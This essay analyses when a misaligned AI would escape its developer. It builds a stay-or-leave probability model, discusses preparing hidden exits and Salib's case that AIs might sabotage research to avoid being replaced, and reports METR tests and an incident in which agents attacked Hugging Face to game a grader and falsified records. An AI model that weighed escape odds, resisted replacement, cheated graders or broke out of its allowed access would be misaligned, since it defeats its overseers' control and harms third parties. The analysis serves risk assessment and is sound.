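Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process from start to finish. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of the production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human work. The share of changes handed over completely to AI agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training had gone wrong. The assessment relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

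Google also tracked its models' scores on 92 tests. Its index of those scores rose by 0.091 points a month before the start of April and 0.118 points a month after. That is 30 percent faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50 percent in early 2026. The scenario attributes about half of all progress to algorithms, so overall progress would be about 25 percent faster. Google's data are therefore consistent both with no effect and with roughly the effect the scenario predicted.

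A small speed-up of this kind can have little effect on a large project as a whole. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that a Google system called AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training by about 1 percent.

By late November, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive. He told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) adds that he wanted people to keep overseeing the process because of the risk of losing control. But *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (unwire.hk, 2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for how much AI's help contributed.

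Both statements may be accurate. Google released several more models between them, and AI can contribute to a gain without making research as a whole significantly faster. The October report is better evidence because it describes how the company measured progress and its conclusion is less flattering. The chief executive, who is trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, has an obvious reason to sound confident.

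The report also found that Argon was above the trend, and attributed this to more computing power and investment. That fits the view that growth depends mostly on access to chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to Mathur. That is nearly 700 times $300 million, the kind of annual income METR imagined for an entire population of rogue AIs.

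### Growth from better algorithms alone

The argument for staying would be weaker if better algorithms could make an AI much more capable with little computing power. The human brain suggests that this is possible in principle. *AI 2027* estimates that a person's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations by age 30. At the rate in the first table, U3's 10,000 escaped chips could perform that many in less than four days.

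Agent-4's design is about 4,000 times less efficient than the brain, so training it to human level takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations, or about 41 years on the same 10,000 chips. With a design as efficient as the brain, training would take about four days, so at some point between those two efficiencies a hidden cluster becomes enough. At RAND's rate of threefold a year, a 4,000-fold improvement would take seven and a half years, but in the stories, AIs find such improvements much faster than people do.

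Once Agent-4 and Sable understand their own thinking, they barely need a training run. For such an AI, taking that understanding out of the datacenter matters more than the number of chips it has.

This argument is weakest on how the AI would discover better algorithms. A shortage of computing power for experiments holds back even OpenBrain. An escaped AI could run far fewer experiments, so it would have to replace most of them with reasoning. The comparison with the brain also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain through a very long series of experiments.

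Even if an escaped AI found a way to make itself more capable, its developer might make the same discovery and apply it to hundreds of times as many chips. The escaped AI would then fail if it had to stay ahead of every other AI, but it might not if it only had to become good enough at hacking or biology to do lasting damage.

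## What a misaligned AI gains and risks by leaving

A shortage of chips limits what an AI could achieve after escaping, but whether an escape makes sense also depends on what the AI would give up. Agent-4 has a good chance of winning from inside OpenBrain, and an escape that people noticed could ruin that chance. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next week has much less to lose.

### The odds of staying and leaving

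Let *s* be the AI's chance of success if it works only from inside, and *e* its chance from outside. Success means getting whatever the AI wants, which in these stories usually requires lasting control. The AI can also try both routes by sending out one copy while the others carry on at the company. Let *d* be the risk that somebody notices the escape and the company then shuts down the copies inside.

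If the inside route stays open, the AI fails only if both routes fail. Treating the routes as independent, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*). If the company closes the inside route, only the outside copy is left, with chance *e*. Trying both therefore succeeds with probability

(1 − *d*)(1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*)) + *de*.

Suppose *s* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.2. Staying gives the AI a 60 percent chance. Trying both gives it 68 percent if *d* is zero, 63 percent if *d* is 0.1 and 44 percent if *d* is 0.5. The two options are equal when *d* is 1/6, or about 0.17, and the AI does better by staying if *d* is higher.

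Now suppose a shutdown is approaching and *s* falls to 0.05. Trying both gives the AI at least a 20 percent chance even if discovery is certain, so leaving is better whatever the value of *d*.

In general, the break-even value of *d* is the odds of success outside divided by the odds of success inside, where the odds for a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Chance of success inside | Break-even *d* if the outside chance is 2% | Break-even *d* if the outside chance is 20% |
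|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 60% | 1.4% | 17% |
| 30% | 5% | 58% |
| 5% | 39% | Leaving is always better |

The middle column relates this calculation to the supply of chips. If an escaped AI could find so few chips that it had only a 2 percent chance of success, a very small risk of discovery would be enough to deter a well-placed AI from leaving.

*d* is the chance that somebody notices multiplied by the chance that the company then ends the inside route. If people have a 50 percent chance of noticing and the company then has a 30 percent chance of acting decisively, *d* is 0.15. With the 60 and 20 percent chances above, that is just low enough for the AI to leave.

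### Agent-4, U3 and the rewritten Agent-4

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the scenarios, but they fit most of the plots. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has a high *s* because it designs its own successor. Its *e* is low and its *d* is fairly high, so it stays.

Clymer's U3 also has a high *s*, since it already controls OpenEye's computers. It leaves because its *d* is very low. OpenEye can't monitor it properly or tolerate a long shutdown, so discovery might not end the inside route. Leaving also improves the prospects of the copies that stay, because the copies outside build the hidden industrial bases that U3 needs before it attacks. The formula treats the two routes as independent, so it understates what U3 gains by leaving.

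In the rewritten scenarios, OpenBrain's suspicions lower *s*. In Ånestrand's version, Agent-4 escapes even though people notice at once, which makes sense if it was about to lose the inside route anyway. In Veld's version, Agent-4 first arranges a theft that nobody traces to it, while it still has a position at OpenBrain to protect. It openly publishes its weights only after the company has shut it down, when it has nothing left to lose there.

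The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the exception. Agent-4's *s* collapses there too, but it stays and loses.

### Preparing an exit in advance

One reader of *AI 2027* argued that Agent-4 could have stayed at OpenBrain while preparing an escape to use only if the company turned against it. The reader thought some such preparations were fairly low-risk. A co-author of the scenario called this the best objection the team had received so far.

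To adapt the formula to this plan, suppose the AI tries the inside route first and uses its exit only if that fails. With *s* at 0.6 and *e* at 0.2, its chance of success rises from 60 to 68 percent. Suppose also that it loses everything if people find its preparations. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below about 12 percent. If *s* has already fallen to 0.3, the AI can accept a risk of discovery of up to about 32 percent.

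But people would be watching more closely by then, so the best time to prepare is before anyone becomes suspicious. The objection is stronger because Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's security during that period.

The author thought a late escape very risky. He replied that preparing a hidden exit also seemed riskier than influencing the company's politics. An Agent-4 that was good at politics would produce the race ending. He hoped the committee could lock Agent-4's shared memory before it had time to react. The reader doubted this, because a lockdown takes planning and testing, which would be hard to hide from the AI in charge of security.

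The reader seems to have the stronger argument about the slowdown ending. The objection makes little difference to the race ending, because Agent-4 gets what it wants there without leaving.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats the AI as one decision-maker, but OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4. If each copy independently had a one in 100,000 chance of deciding to leave, the chance that at least one would is 95 percent. A single copy's attempt would put all the others at risk. But copies of the same model may reason alike, in which case nearly all of them would try or none would.

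The formula also leaves out time. An AI can stay now and leave later, but rival AIs make waiting risky. If a rival had a 5 percent chance each month of making success from inside impossible, an *s* of 0.6 would fall to about 0.44 in six months. Rivals, or people who noticed the escape, could also hunt an escaped copy, which would lower *e*, but the formula uses the same *e* whether or not people notice.

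The AI also has to act on its own estimates, which may be wrong, especially if it has never tried to survive outside. Suppose it estimates *e* at 0.2 when the true value is 0.02. If *s* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.1, the AI expects leaving to raise its chance to 63 percent, but leaving lowers it to 55 percent.

Finally, an AI might have no long-term plan. If it wants only to finish its current task, its chances of taking over the company don't matter to it. It might still break out of its developer's controls, but only to finish that task.

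### Salib's case against self-improvement

An AI that wants to become more capable after escaping also faces the risk that a stronger version of it might not share its goals. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, developed this point in a May 2024 paper. The usual argument that AI endangers people has three parts: a capable AI can have almost any goal, almost any goal gives it reason to seek resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to give it the right goal. Salib argues that all three apply just as well to an AI that is considering making a more capable one.

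His example is an AI that people reward for making paper clips. During training it comes to care about bending metal, which isn't quite the same. It then trains a stronger AI with the same reward. The new AI discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to care about casting. It does better on the original reward, but it is a powerful rival to the first AI because it will take metal away from bending. Copying the reward doesn't copy the goal, because the goal is spread across billions of numbers that the first AI can't read any better than people can.

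Making exact copies avoids retraining, but Salib thinks it can also go wrong. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so an AI trained to bend metal may learn to want to do the bending itself. A copy would then want the same for itself and compete for the metal. Salib doesn't apply this to escape, but it implies that an AI that sends a copy of itself out of the datacenter might be creating a competitor.

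Whether an AI improves itself then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: understanding the danger, improving itself, and aligning the improved version. Salib expects AIs to gain them in that order, because each seems harder than the one before. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. So he predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

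If Salib is right, an escaped AI would be more likely to copy itself or hide than to make itself more capable. Sable does roughly this when it puts off improving itself for three years. Clippy instead trains a much larger model from scratch within days, the kind of improvement Salib thinks an AI has most reason to fear.

Salib accepts that an AI that solved alignment could improve itself without risk. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* solves it before building Agent-5, and Sable eventually solves it too. Salib's paper therefore doesn't refute either story, but it shows how much both depend on a breakthrough in understanding how an AI thinks.

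The argument is weaker when the AI can't keep things as they are. If OpenBrain is going to train a successor anyway, and that successor almost certainly won't share Agent-4's goals, Agent-4 could easily be better off building one that might. Salib recognises that people may keep advancing capabilities whatever AIs prefer, and suggests that AIs might respond by quietly sabotaging human research with bugs and misleading results. They would also have a selfish reason to do this, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Such sabotage is much easier from inside, so an AI that feared its successor might stay to prevent it from being built, which is the opposite of Agent-4's reason for staying.

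Some improvements carry little risk for the AI. Salib considers faster hardware relatively safe for it, though building a chip factory would attract attention. An escaped AI could also rent more chips, or give itself better tools or notes without retraining. These changes might be enough to make it more dangerous without changing its goals.

AI progress hasn't paused since 2024, and AIs now write much of the code at leading developers. People still decide to train the next model, so this doesn't refute Salib. But the AIs writing the code evidently aren't stopping that progress, which suggests that they either don't fear their successors or don't act on that fear.

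### METR's tests inside AI companies

Alex, Agent-4 and Sable can all wait until the odds favour them. Until 2026 there was little evidence on whether real models behaved this way inside AI companies. In May, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

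The motive was usually ordinary. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), extra computing power helps an agent finish its task, and training strongly rewards agents for appearing to finish. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, but the account had run out of credit. Claude recognized what the instructions required, noted that the scorer checked only the output, and found a free model online instead. On one programming task that METR had made very hard, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts.

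METR's David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic working out how a hostile Claude might set up a rogue deployment. He found gaps in the monitoring that would let an agent run roughly one copy of a frontier model unwatched. But an ambitious plan would take many steps, and he expected the company to catch the agent within days or at most weeks. The models were also poor at strategy, and when METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 plans that would work and 16 that wouldn't, they did little better than chance at telling which plans would work.

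At least some companies protected their models' weights better than their computers. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. An agent at a company with this rule would therefore find it easier to misuse the datacenter than to leave it.

Agents also did not look ready to support themselves if they escaped. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000, with instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs.

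So in the spring of 2026, both *s* and *e* were probably close to zero for any takeover. The agents had a reason to break rules, but they lacked the judgement for a patient plan.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two months later, a much larger case occurred at OpenAI. On 7 July the company resumed tests with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain hidden text, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had turned off some safeguards to see how capable the agents were.

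Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one left a request for help in a shared software store, and others replied.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident, which they describe in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took private data and code. Roughly 95 percent of the agents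 involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were mostly trying to fool a grader. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and mistakenly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face, another company, hoping its private data would show how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

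METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details more broadly | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
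| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR's researchers had no time to check these classifications in detail, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the participating models. The 97 is so high that modest errors wouldn't change the main finding, but the smaller figures are less certain.

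The agents generally understood that Hugging Face was outside their task. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but avoided anything that might delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Such hesitation rarely stopped an agent, and over 90 percent of those already active on the board joined in.

### Breaking out to finish a task

The agents crossed one boundary after another because each seemed to block them from a passing score. None of the seven motives is survival or getting the model's own weights out of OpenAI, which is the main difference between this incident and the escapes in the stories. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, some waited for access to return or told the others that a stolen login had stopped working.

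The stay-or-leave calculation still fits these agents well if success means passing the task. An agent with an impossible task believes it has almost no chance of passing legitimately, so it has little to lose by going out of bounds. In that respect it resembles an Agent-4 facing shutdown.

The agents sometimes put the group ahead of themselves. Some that believed they had already spoiled their own chances agreed to try experiments that would probably end their runs but might help the others. One early organiser passed its notes to an agent with the same task and more time left. Agent-4's copies also put their group first, but the group at OpenAI was trying to cheat on a test.

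Their attempts at concealment were similarly narrow. In the cases METR saw, these were meant to deceive the automated grader, not people. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7 percent managed to falsify small parts. The agents left their reasoning visible, which a patient schemer like U3 would be unlikely to do.

The incident is also some of the best evidence so far about *d*. The agents were not discreet, and OpenAI staff noticed them several times before stopping them. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board. A security alert on 27 June led staff to a test run whose agents were misusing the software store, but OpenAI reports that they didn't think they needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. Staff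 rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI began the response that ended the activity only after another alert on 19 July.

In response, OpenAI had shut down the family of models responsible and locked away the weights it had found by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. The AI had avoided serious consequences for about eight weeks, then lost everything at once. The early leniency would encourage an AI considering escape, but the eventual shutdown would not. Such an AI would also have to expect a less forgiving response next time, since OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and promised tighter control of weights and closer monitoring.

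Shutting down one model may not undo all its work. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. They could benefit from the earlier agents' work without sharing a long-term plan with them.

The distinction between finishing a task and planning to escape could also blur. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this probing, and that the more serious kinds became more common as training went on. An agent that learns to gain access because access is useful for many tasks has learned much of what an escape requires, and it would take its own weights if a task gave it a reason to. But the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

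These cases don't rule out an AI that is waiting for better odds, because it would look like one that was behaving well. OpenAI is now training its models against the behaviour it saw in July. If such incidents become rarer, the models may have learned to respect the limits, or they may only have learned to wait, as Cotra warned in 2022.
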